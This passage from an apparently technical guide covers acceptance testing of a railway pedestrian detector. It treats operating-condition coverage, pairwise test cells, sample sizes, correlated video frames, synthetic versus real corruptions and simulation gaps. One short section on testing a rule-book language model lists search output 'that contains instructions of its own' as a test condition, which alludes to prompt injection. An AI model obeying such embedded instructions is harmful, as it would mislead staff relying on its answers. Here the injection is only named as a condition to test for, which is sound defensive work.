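| Background | Whether a platform is in the picture | Open track; station |

Light must be measured "away from lamps" because a lit platform at midnight may measure 50 lux, which would count as dusk even though the track beyond it is dark. A lens with more than 15% dirt is outside the ODD, so the train needs a runtime monitor for dirt or a rule for cleaning the lens.

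### Counting combinations and removing the impossible ones

The five factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, or test cells. Each additional three-level factor would triple that number. EASA suggests dividing the space of possible inputs into boxes in this way and counting the data in each, but lets the applicant choose the size of the boxes.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned that suggestion into a procedure. Several of them also worked on the DLR framework. The steps run in this order:

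1. Combine related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if that does not hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. Work out how the remaining factors depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to danger.
4. Divide each factor into levels, with finer levels where a small change matters more.
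5. Check every remaining combination for data, and list the empty ones as new test scenarios.

In step 3, even if a statistical model shows that a combination such as snow at a certain temperature is unlikely, it stays on the list unless the certification authority agrees to drop it. This strictness seems right for a detector, because suppliers have few pictures of rare conditions and the component is likely to be weak in them.

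The group applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided its network's five inputs into 100 levels of relative altitude, 32 levels for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 levels for the seconds until the aircraft are closest, and 9 previous advisories, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory to one level each, which left 192,000 combinations.

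Physics removed more of them. The group treated a vertical gap below 100 feet as a conflict and assumed that the aircraft could climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, about 53.3 feet a second, while the other aircraft flew level. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the present gap is no larger than

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With 10 seconds left, for example, this is 633 feet, so a gap of 1,000 feet needs no test. At about 26 seconds or more, the full 1,500-foot range remains relevant. The group also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. These two rules cut the list by 60.2%, to 76,416 combinations.

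The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Without the two rules, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

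The claim that the procedure keeps every combination relevant to safety may be too strong. The altitude rule is based on physics, but the much larger cut from 55 million combinations to 192,000 depends partly on the choice to simulate only aircraft that fly level, and real aircraft may climb. Removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the network will not advise them to turn back towards each other, which is the sort of error a test might look for.

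Stefani and colleagues also point out that one data point is enough to make a combination count as covered. Coverage therefore shows that somebody tried the component under those conditions, whether or not it gave the right answer. Their method needs factors that have an order, so it can handle light, which engineers can express in lux, but not background. EASA concedes that nobody can list every background in advance. "Station" in the railway table is therefore a crude level, and the test team should fill it with pictures from many stations.

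Which combinations are impossible depends on the railway line. If every station lay on a curve where the camera could see only 300 metres ahead, no picture could combine "far" with "station", and 18 of the 108 cells would be impossible. In this example, the stations are on straight track, so all 108 cells remain.

Levels that are too wide can hide failures. Suppose the component works up to 8 mm of rain an hour and fails above that. Most rain is lighter, so a random selection of pictures from a level of 0.5 to 10 mm would contain few failures. The team could split the level in two, or take a fixed share of the pictures from its upper end.

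### Complete data and realistic data

A data set can include every condition but in the wrong proportions. EASA therefore asks for completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole ODD, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the distribution expected in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from August, deals with representativeness.

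To judge representativeness, developers need an expected distribution for each factor. The August paper recommends taking it from real measurements if they exist and otherwise, in order of preference, from simulations, a physical argument, or expert opinion and existing standards. If none of these is available, the developers mark the factor as undefined. For precipitation, the railway could use the weather records of stations along the line.

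One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where P is the expected share of each level and Q the share in the data:

D = Σ P × log(P/Q).

D is zero when the expected and supplied shares are identical. Suppose the railway expects 70% dry weather, 25% rain and 5% snow, while the supplier's pictures are 90% dry, 9.5% rain and 0.5% snow. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.18. The DLR group recommends corrective sampling from 0.15 and counts 0.5 or more as a failure. These thresholds are the group's own guidance, and EASA has set none.

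The collision-avoidance data covered 89.65% of the 100 levels of relative altitude. But the divergence was 1.04, because the simulated aircraft were mostly within 500 feet of each other and the expected distribution was much wider. Cramér's V, a second measure, was 0.17 for the same data, which is good on the group's scale. The rating therefore depends heavily on the measure. The expected distributions in this demonstration came from expert opinion. The group rejected a third measure, the chi-squared test, because the data had so many rows that the test showed a significant mismatch even for a factor whose data were almost perfectly uniform.

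The two DLR papers examined data from the same earlier experiments, although they used different altitude ranges. The data covered nearly all of the altitude range and all of the time range when each was considered separately, but only 2.62% of the combinations of altitude, time and vertical speed. Similarly, a supplier may report that its pictures include night, snow and dirty lenses but have no picture with all three.

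An acceptance test set that reflects how often each condition occurs may contain too few examples of rare conditions to measure the component's performance in them. For example, a realistic set of 10,000 pictures might contain only two people far away on a snowy night. The test team can instead collect a fixed number of examples for each cell, or combination of conditions, and weight the results by how often that combination occurs. The team can then check each cell's result against its limit and use the weighted average to estimate the component's performance over a year.

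### Conditions for a language model

The same procedure works for components that do not process pictures. Suppose the railway also wants a language model, a component that generates text, to answer staff questions about the rule book. Light and rain do not affect it, but these three factors could:

- Wording: a plain question, one full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes, or one that assumes something false.
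- Context length: the amount of text that the model receives along with the question, for instance 1,000, 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such a model processes).
- Tool output: what a search program returns to the model, which may be the right rule, an outdated rule, nothing, or a document that contains instructions of its own.

These levels make 36 combinations, and 12 are enough to include every pair of levels. Some combinations may be impossible here as well. For example, if the search program supplies all the long text, an empty search result cannot occur with 100,000 tokens. The position of the relevant rule could be another factor, since a model may overlook a passage in the middle of a long document.

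### Nine cells that contain every pair

Testing all 108 railway cells thoroughly would take many pictures. A common compromise is pairwise testing, in which the team chooses a few cells so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. According to the August paper by Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates coverage of pairs in one of its objectives, so this approach has some regulatory support. The April procedure instead requires data for every possible combination.

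The railway example has 67 different pairs of levels. Light and precipitation alone account for nine of them, and a cell can contain only one of those nine, so no set with fewer than nine cells could be enough. Nine are in fact sufficient, with this construction. Number the levels of light r = 0, 1, 2 for day, dusk and night, and the levels of precipitation c = 0, 1, 2 for dry, rain and snow. Each combination of r and c makes one cell, and the other factors follow from these rules:

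- Distance is (r + c) mod 3, the remainder after dividing by 3, with 0 for near, 1 for middle and 2 for far.
- The lens is dirty when (r − c) mod 3 = 1, and clean otherwise. For a negative difference, add 3 first.
- The background is a station when (r, c) is (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) or (1,0), and open track otherwise.

| Cell | Light | Precipitation | Distance | Lens | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
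| 1 | Day | Dry | Near | Clean | Station |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Middle | Clean | Open |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Far | Dirty | Open |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Middle | Dirty | Station |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Far | Clean | Station |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Near | Clean | Open |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Far | Clean | Open |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Near | Dirty | Open |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Middle | Clean | Station |

A reader can check any pair by looking down two columns. For example, "far" occurs with day, dusk and night in cells 3, 5 and 7, and with a dirty lens in cell 3. If the line made some pairs impossible, the team would have to rebuild the table, because deleting a cell would also delete its other pairs.

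The nine cells leave 99 others untested and cover only 90 of the 171 possible combinations of three levels. Night and rain appear together only in cell 8, where the person is near, so the test would provide no evidence about a person far away on a rainy night. No cell combines night, a dirty lens and a station, although dirt on the lens scatters the light of platform lamps and could easily hide someone standing below them.

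Testing every combination of levels would take at least 27 cells, because light, precipitation and distance have three levels each. A smaller plan would keep the nine cells and add a few combinations that engineers and drivers consider dangerous. For example, the railway might add a tenth cell that combines night, rain, far distance, a dirty lens and a station. If the component fails in one of the nine cells, finding the responsible factor takes further tests of how the factors interact.

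### A limit for each cell

Suppose the component misses 0.5% of people in 95% of encounters and 8% in the remaining 5%. Its average miss rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%.

That meets an overall limit of 1%, as the supplier's average did in the earlier rainy-night example. But the difficult conditions make up only 5% of encounters and account for 46% of misses. The railway can prevent this by requiring a miss rate below 1% in every cell.

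Setting a limit for each cell also means that the buyer does not need an exact forecast of the weather. An average of numbers that are all below 1% is itself below 1%, whatever the weights, so a component that meets the limit in every cell also meets it on a line with twice as much snow. This holds only for cells that the component has passed, so passing nine of 108 does not justify a claim about all lines.

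The National Academies propose something similar for public data sets in safety-critical fields. They want each data set divided into scenarios, with an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a component to keep risk (harm multiplied by probability) below a tolerance across a range of possible mixtures of scenarios.

The railway can account for severity by setting different limits for different conditions. If a train needs 600 metres to stop, only an alarm in the "far" level lets it stop before reaching the person. The railway might therefore allow a miss rate of 0.5% there and 1% elsewhere. The same cells also need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise the supplier could reduce misses by making the component raise an alarm for every bush.

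Some buyers may also want to limit how much the miss rate varies between conditions. A component with a miss rate of 0.05% by day and 0.9% at night meets the 1% limit in both, but its performance depends strongly on light, and a night slightly darker than those tested could push it over the limit. A rule such as "no cell may have more than five times the miss rate of the best one" could reject this component, but measuring such small rates takes so many encounters that the railway would do better to treat a large ratio as a reason for more tests near the edge of the ODD.

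### How many encounters each cell needs

An encounter is one person on the track on one occasion. The component either finds or misses the person. The team wants to conclude from a limited number of encounters that the true miss rate in a cell is below 1%.

The simplest plan allows no misses. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of exactly 1%, this is 0.99ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a component this poor would pass at most 5% of the time:

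0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The cell therefore needs 299 encounters with no miss. Statisticians describe the result as "below 1% at 95% confidence", which means that a component with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The 95% is not the chance that the component is good, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

A stricter limit increases the number in proportion. For 0.5%, the cell needs 598 encounters without a miss.

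The no-miss plan is hard on good components, because a single unlucky picture is enough to fail them. A more forgiving plan allows up to two misses. The chance of passing at a true rate of 1% is then the sum of the chances of zero, one and two misses:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1)/2 × 0.01² × 0.99ⁿ⁻² ≤ 0.05.

With 627 encounters the sum is 5.02%, and with 628 it is 4.98%, so the plan needs 628. Both plans give the buyer the same protection, but they treat a good component very differently. Consider one with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every cell, ten times better than the limit:

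| Plan for each cell | Encounters in nine cells | Chance of passing one cell | Chance of passing all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 encounters, no miss | 2,691 | 74% | 7% |
| 628 encounters, at most two misses | 5,652 | 97% | 79% |

The last column is the ninth power of the unrounded values in the column before it, assuming that results in different cells are independent. Under the no-miss plan, the railway would reject this component 93 times in 100. Doubling the test effort is probably cheaper than rejecting a good product and starting again with another supplier.

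A component with a true miss rate of 0.5% also meets the requirement, but even with two misses allowed per cell, it would pass all nine cells only about once in 4,600 attempts. The supplier therefore has to aim for roughly a tenth of the limit, and should know this before training starts. If the railway used the two-miss plan in all 108 cells, the test would take 67,824 encounters, and even the component with a 0.1% miss rate would pass only 6% of the time. Using more cells thus requires a larger sample and more permitted misses in each.

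Adding cells does not weaken the buyer's protection, because the component has to pass every cell. If its true rate is 1% or more in any of them, its chance of passing the whole test is at most 5%.

Both parties have to agree on the plan before the test. If the supplier can start with 299 encounters and, after a miss, continue to 628 under the other rule, a component with a true miss rate of 1% has two chances to pass the cell, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 8%. The supplier should also report every attempt, because a pass on the sixth attempt after five failures is weak evidence.

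### Why video frames are not independent encounters

The calculations assume that each encounter provides new information. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 300 in ten seconds, which is more than the required 299, but all of them may show the same man in the same dark coat. The detections would then be correlated, like the misses in successive pictures described earlier. The team would learn whether the component can detect that man, but not whether it can detect a child or someone lying down.

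Suppose the team takes 30 pictures from each of ten encounters, and the component either finds the person in all 30 or misses them in all 30. The 300 pictures then provide only ten results. If the component misses no one in ten independent encounters, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Real pictures are usually less alike than that. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

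N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of pictures, m the number from each encounter, and ρ the correlation between results within an encounter. With 300 pictures, 30 per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19. The correlation is hard to estimate when the component makes few mistakes, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to rescue a small test.

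The safest method is to use one picture from each encounter and select it at random before the component runs. A tester who picks it afterwards may choose the clearest one without meaning to. If an encounter counted as a success whenever the component found the person in any of several pictures, the test would measure the alarm system instead of the component.

Separate encounters can also resemble each other. If five volunteers cross the track 60 times each on one evening, all 300 encounters involve the same five coats, the same cloud and the same smear on the lens. The team should spread the encounters over many people, dates and places, and report how many of each it used. Test questions for the rule book's language model should likewise cover many rules, because asking one question in 300 slightly different ways tests the model's knowledge of only one rule.

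Independent encounters are the hardest part of the test data to collect. Very few people stand on a railway line on a snowy night, and railways try to keep people off the track, so the team will have to stage or generate most of the 628 encounters that each cell needs.

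## Producing the test conditions

A test team can fill a cell by sorting existing recordings by condition, staging encounters on a real track, altering real pictures with software, or generating scenes by computer. Control over the conditions increases roughly in that order, but the pictures also become less like those the camera will record in service. Altered and generated pictures are substitutes, so the team needs evidence that real conditions would give a similar miss rate.

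### Recordings sorted by condition

Trains that already carry cameras supply pictures at little extra cost. The team looks up light and precipitation in weather records, estimates each person's distance from the apparent width of the track at their feet, and assigns the picture to its cell. Most of the expense is labelling. Public data will not fill many cells, since *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) counts only seven open data sets from 2019 to 2023 that label people in recordings from the front of a train, all relatively small.

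With sorted recordings, nobody controls which conditions occur together, so the cause of a high miss rate is as hard to isolate as it is on a running train. The labels can also be incomplete, because a labeller can mark only people who are visible. On a dark, wet night, the people who are hardest to see will be missing from the labels, and the component's failure to report them will not count as a miss. Sorted recordings therefore tend to understate the component's miss rate in the cells with the worst conditions.

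Small cells also produce differences by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) grouped test pictures for ten skin-disease models by skin type. The models' scores differed more from one another on some skin types than on the whole test set, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the pictures to see how much variation chance would produce. Chance could easily explain the variation in a group of 437 pictures (p = 0.29), but less easily the variation in a group of 798 (p = 0.03). A railway team can shuffle its weather labels in the same way before attributing a difference to the weather.

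### Staged trials

Tagiew and colleagues staged recordings at a rail test centre in Görlitz, Germany, filming amateur actors from a locomotive. The actors included children, elderly people, a person lying on the track and someone in a kangaroo costume, and some wore warning jackets. The 61 video sequences yielded 12,205 labelled frames. An algorithm proposed the boxes around people and human labellers corrected them, which saved up to 60% of the manual work.

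In a staged trial, the team knows where everybody stood, so it can count people whom no labeller could find in the picture. It can also put the same person at 200, 600 and 1,000 metres and change only their coat. However, the team has to pay for a closed track, a train, a crew and safety staff, and tests in snow still depend on the weather.

The Görlitz recordings all come from one day, 24 April 2024, and include no night scenes. Each sequence has about 200 frames, so the recordings contain far fewer independent encounters than frames. To protect the actors, the train always moved away from them. People therefore shrink from frame to frame instead of growing, which matters little for a component that processes frames one at a time but does matter for one that compares successive frames. The researchers left faces unblurred so that a component could not use blurred patches as a shortcut for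 detecting people.

Dirt on the lens is the easiest factor to stage. The team can photograph the same scene with and without a smeared glass plate in front of the camera.

### Real pictures altered by software

Software can add one condition at a time to a real picture, as in Paterson and colleagues' fog test. This takes little computing, and the original labels stay valid because nobody in the picture has moved.

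Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned this approach into a standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as compression.

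To score a model on one corruption, they compared it with AlexNet, an older network. If E_s is the model's error rate at severity s and B_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error (CE) is

CE = Σ E_s / Σ B_s, summed over the five severities.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. But a model can get a good CE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

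Relative CE = Σ (E_s − E_clean) / Σ (B_s − B_clean).

Suppose a new railway component misses 0.5% of people in clear pictures and 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11% at five levels of fog. The old component misses 3% in clear pictures and 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12% in fog (all the railway numbers in this section are illustrative). The new component's CE is 25/35, or 71%, so it makes fewer errors in fog. Its relative CE is 22.5/20, or about 113%, so fog raises its miss rate more, on average, than it raises the old component's. Relative CE is the closer measure of environmental dependence. Neither figure shows that the new component already reaches the 1% limit in the lightest fog, so an acceptance report should also give the miss rate at each level.

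Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and an average corruption error (CE) of 76.7%. On the relative measure, however, the ResNet family showed no real gain in robustness over AlexNet.

#### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions used pictures modified by software, while the natural ones used unmodified pictures from a new source. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, came from an attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test set with new photographs.

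More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so the researchers first removed this effect. They fitted a curve to 78 standard models that predicts a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on the standard set),

where β is the fitted curve. If models with 80% on the standard set usually reach 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

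Taori and colleagues then compared models' effective robustness under artificial corruptions with that on ImageNetV2. The two were only weakly correlated (0.24). Several models did well on corruptions but gained little or nothing on the new photographs. They concluded that average robustness across many artificial corruptions does not predict robustness to natural changes. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than others, but none was consistent.

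The natural test sets contain new photographs, unusual settings and video frames, and none isolates the effect of weather. Performance in artificial fog is only weakly linked to performance on new photographs of household objects, but this does not show whether it predicts performance in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared like with like. They used models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. Each model had trained on the same street pictures, and the researchers tested it on artificial corruptions of medium severity and on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then correlated the two sets of scores across models:

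| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues regard the average as a reliable stand-in for comparing models. This does not necessarily revise the 2020 result, because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues did not subtract what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, so part of the 0.759 correlation may only reflect that models with high ordinary accuracy also do well in other conditions. Their correlations also concern how the models rank, so a buyer could reasonably use artificial snow to choose between two suppliers but would still not know how many people either component misses in real snow. Artificial frost predicted real fog better than artificial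 fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it can replace.

Current models may already have seen the test corruptions in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training, contains pictures much like the ImageNet-C corruptions. Recent models' similarly high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions instead of an ability to cope with new ones. Li and colleagues replaced the ImageNet-C corruptions with six highly artificial distortions, including mosaics and stickers, on which scores spread out again. Those distortions measure general robustness but match no cell in the railway's test. For the railway, training on real rain is an advantage, and the worry is that a supplier trained on the same rain filter that the test team uses.

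*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a preprint by two high-school authors, gives an example of that effect, though other researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it. It tested three detectors that look for people in drone pictures. When software reduced the light to about 1/22 of its original level, all three found nobody. In a test on 300 real night pictures, before any further training, only 2 of 759 people were detected. The artificial and real results agree, but only because both are close to zero, so they are weak evidence about dusk, where a component may find most people. Further training on milder artificial darkness let the detectors find 6 to 19% of people at the 1/22 level, but it did not help on real night pictures.

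#### Making the alteration realistic

Fog shows how a simple filter can go wrong. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts fog filters written to stress a model with physical simulations that depend on distance, density or visibility. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use a standard physical formula for haze:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t),

where J is the clear pixel, A is the colour of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through. In even fog, t shrinks by the same factor with every additional metre. If half the light gets through 100 metres of fog, a quarter gets through 200 metres and only 1.6% gets through 600. A filter that sets t to one half across the whole picture would leave a person at 600 metres far too visible, and the component would pass a cell that it might fail on the line.

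The strength of the effect should also match real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, uses two measurements of a picture's appearance for rain and two for snow. Each artificial level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measurements in real-weather pictures. This rules out implausible rain, but pictures with similar measurements can still differ in ways that affect detection. Vinaykumar and Kamasani produced artificial smoke and dust with almost identical contrast, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

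Darkening a daytime picture is even harder to get right. The sun's shadows stay in the picture, while lit platform lamps, headlight glare and reflections on the windscreen are missing. A real camera would also lengthen its exposure at night, which would blur anything that moves.

Finally, the team should fix the component's detection threshold, the score above which it reports a person, before the test begins. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose theirs on clean pictures and kept it for all conditions, because a drone crew cannot readjust it during a search. A train driver also cannot readjust the threshold when it starts to rain.

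### Simulated and generated scenes

In a simulation, the team builds a virtual track, places a person on it, and chooses the light and weather. The software calculates what the camera would record and labels the image automatically, since the person's position is already specified. Simulation can also produce scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child in front of an approaching train at night.

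*SynRailObs* (2025) combines real backgrounds with generated obstacles. It starts with 10,000 real track pictures from five countries, in sun, rain and snow, all without people or vehicles. An image generator creates people and other obstacles from text descriptions, and software places them on the track. The added figures may have unnatural edges or light from the wrong side, and a component may react to those flaws. The team can check for this by pasting in sacks and bushes the same way. If the component reports them as people, it may be reacting to the pasting.

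Most of the work in simulation comes before the first usable picture. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated runway pictures for landing aircraft with five programs, three based on satellite images and two flight simulators. Rendering took 15 to 40 hours per program on ordinary computers. The position of the same runway corner differed by a few metres between programs, enough to make a label useless, so the researchers had to calibrate each program separately. The researchers also discarded roughly a quarter of the planned pictures, for instance because the camera was inside a hill or the runway markings were missing.

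*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of simulated tests for automated driving. It defines the reality gap as the difference between what a simulation produces and its counterpart in the real world. A simulation that is easier than reality can hide failures and create false confidence. One with unrealistic flaws can cause false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that would never happen on the road.

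Bougacha and colleagues measured how much the choice of program matters by training detectors on pictures from either one program or all five, then testing them on pictures from all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others. The detector trained on all five programs had the best average. The comparison included no real flights, but there is little reason to trust a detector with a real camera if it fails when only the drawing software changes. A supplier who trains and tests with one simulator would not discover this failure.

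*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes real sensors and uses the same obstacle layouts in simulation, in mixed reality (which combines real and virtual elements) and in the real world. For each setting, the researchers matched 800 camera pictures from 8 configurations and compared them pixel by pixel. They did the same with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, by calculating how far apart corresponding points were.

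Such a comparison helps engineers repair a simulator, but a buyer needs to know whether the component misses the same people in simulation as in reality. A different shade of gravel changes thousands of pixels and may not matter, while a slightly blurred outline at 800 metres changes only a few but may make the component miss a person. Of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 (26%) combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. They add that even this combination does not establish which differences change a test's verdict.

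*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving, reports a similar distinction. Participants said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. The railway component only does perception, so it depends on the part of a simulation that is hardest to get right. A sensible first test is to compare the component's performance on a real dry day and a simulated one. If it misses more people on the simulated day, the simulation itself is causing misses, and the team cannot yet learn anything from simulated rain.

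### Why the exact trained version must be tested

Even with perfect test pictures, a result applies only to the model that processed them. Developers start training from random numbers, so training twice on the same data gives two different models, even if both score equally on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this with 50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines those random choices. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted ones.

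The researchers call the cause underspecification. The training data and the standard test allow many ways of solving the task, and nothing in the process selects the one that also works in new conditions. This differs from the shortcut in the pneumonia study, where relying on the hospital improved the score, so training rewarded it. In an underspecified process, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, and chance determines which model the developers get.

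More training data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 networks that started from a model trained on about 300 million pictures. Their ordinary accuracy was 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but on low-contrast pictures the standard deviation was 1.9 points. The scores of ten models that detect diabetic eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

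The railway's test results apply only to the set of trained weights that was tested. If the supplier retrains the component after the snow test, even with the same program and data, the miss rate in snow may change while the average stays the same. The supplier can train ten versions and keep the one that does best in snow, but the final snow test then needs pictures that were not used to train or choose that version.

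### Justifying a substitute

Before the team uses altered or simulated pictures to fill cells, it should test some cells both ways. It chooses these cells in advance and includes the ones it expects to be hardest. It then runs the same version of the component, with the same threshold, on real and substitute encounters. Suppose it does this for artificial rain in six cells, all with a clean lens and open track, using 1,000 independent encounters of each kind:

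| Cell | Missed in real rain | Missed in artificial rain |
|---|---|---|
| Day, near | 2 | 1 |
| Day, far | 6 | 5 |
| Dusk, middle | 5 | 3 |
| Dusk, far | 9 | 7 |
| Night, near | 7 | 4 |
| Night, far | 24 | 8 |

The artificial rain puts the cells in nearly the right order. Only "day, far" and "night, near" change places, and the rank correlation is 0.94, so it could help the team decide where to look for further failures. But with artificial rain, the miss rate for distant people at night is 0.8%, below the 1% limit, while the real rate is 2.4%. The team therefore has to reject artificial rain for the night cells and collect real encounters for them.

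By day and at dusk the results are closer. Across those four cells the component missed 22 of 4,000 people in real rain and 16 of 4,000 in artificial rain, a difference of 0.15 percentage points. Both numbers come from samples, so the true difference may be larger. With the usual normal approximation, its upper limit at 95% confidence is

0.15 + 1.645 × 0.154 ≈ 0.40 percentage points.

The team allows for this error in the remaining rain cells for day and dusk. To support a claimed miss rate of 1%, the component must show a miss rate below 0.6% in artificial rain, which takes at least 498 encounters without a miss instead of 299. The allowance and the cell's own result each have a 5% chance of being too favourable, so the combined risk can reach 10%. The calculation assumes the gap is about the same in every day and dusk cell. It doesn't cover snow or dirty lenses, which need their own comparison.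 The team should repeat the calculation whenever the supplier changes the component.

If a simulator can copy each staged encounter, the team can combine real and simulated results using a statistical method called control variates, as *Sim2Val* (2025) does. Suppose the component misses 2.4% of people in 1,000 staged encounters and 2.0% in simulated copies of them. In 20,000 simulated encounters from the same list of scenarios, it misses 2.6%. The staged selection was apparently too easy by the difference between the two simulated rates, 0.6 percentage points, so the simplest version of the method adds that to the real estimate, raising it from 2.4% to 3.0%.

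The full method scales this correction according to how closely the paired results agree. With a very large simulated set and a correlation of r, the team needs only 1 − r² times as many real encounters for the same precision, or 36% as many if r is 0.8. The pairs correct for the simulator's average error, but the team must choose the staged encounters at random from the list of scenarios. If the component rarely misses anyone, the team will also have few misses from which to estimate r.

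For the railway example, the sources could be divided like this:

| Factor | Main source | Supplement | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Recordings by day, staged trials at dusk and night | Darkened pictures, for dusk only | Miss rates at real dusk |
| Precipitation | Recordings and staged trials in real rain and snow | Artificial rain and snow within the range of real weather | Real and artificial results at each level of light |
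| Distance | Staged trials with people at measured positions | Simulated scenes | Height of the person in pixels, and haze |
| Lens | Smeared glass in front of the camera | Photographed dirt that software lays over pictures | Share of the glass covered, and glare from lamps |
| Background | Recordings from many stations | Generated people on real track pictures | Response to pasted objects that are not people |

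## Finding the conditions in which the component fails

Once the cells contain enough encounters, the test team can look for the conditions that cause misses. The first analysis below uses results that the team already has. The later ones need more pictures, computing or access to the network, so the team should begin with the analyses that need the fewest extra resources and continue only where doubt remains or where a miss would be especially dangerous.

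### Results for each condition

Suppose the team tests 1,000 independent encounters in each of four cells, all in dry weather and at middle distance (the railway numbers in this section are illustrative):

| Cell | People missed | Miss rate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clean lens | 4 | 0.4% | 0.1 to 0.9% |
| Day, dirty lens | 9 | 0.9% | 0.5 to 1.6% |
| Night, clean lens | 8 | 0.8% | 0.4 to 1.4% |
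| Night, dirty lens | 60 | 6.0% | 4.8 to 7.4% |

A confidence interval is the range of true miss rates compatible with a result. A 90% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end matches the 95% confidence that the acceptance plan uses. Only the first cell has a miss rate demonstrably below the 1% limit, and the last one clearly fails. In the other two, the measured rate is below the limit but the true rate may not be, so the team needs more encounters there.

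The intervals are also a reason for caution when comparing conditions. With a clean lens, the component missed 8 people at night and 4 by day. If light made no difference, 12 misses would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 39% of the time.

This analysis takes almost no effort, and every project should do it. It shows in which conditions the component misses people, but not why. With 108 cells, about five intervals could also lie entirely above the true rate by chance. The team should retest a suspicious cell with new encounters before the supplier changes anything.

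### Increasing one factor until the component breaks the limit

A sweep can show how the miss rate changes within a wide level such as "dirty lens", where dirt covers 2 to 15% of the glass. The team increases one factor in steps, keeps the people, scenes and other factors the same, and notes where the miss rate passes the limit, as in the fog test by Paterson and colleagues.

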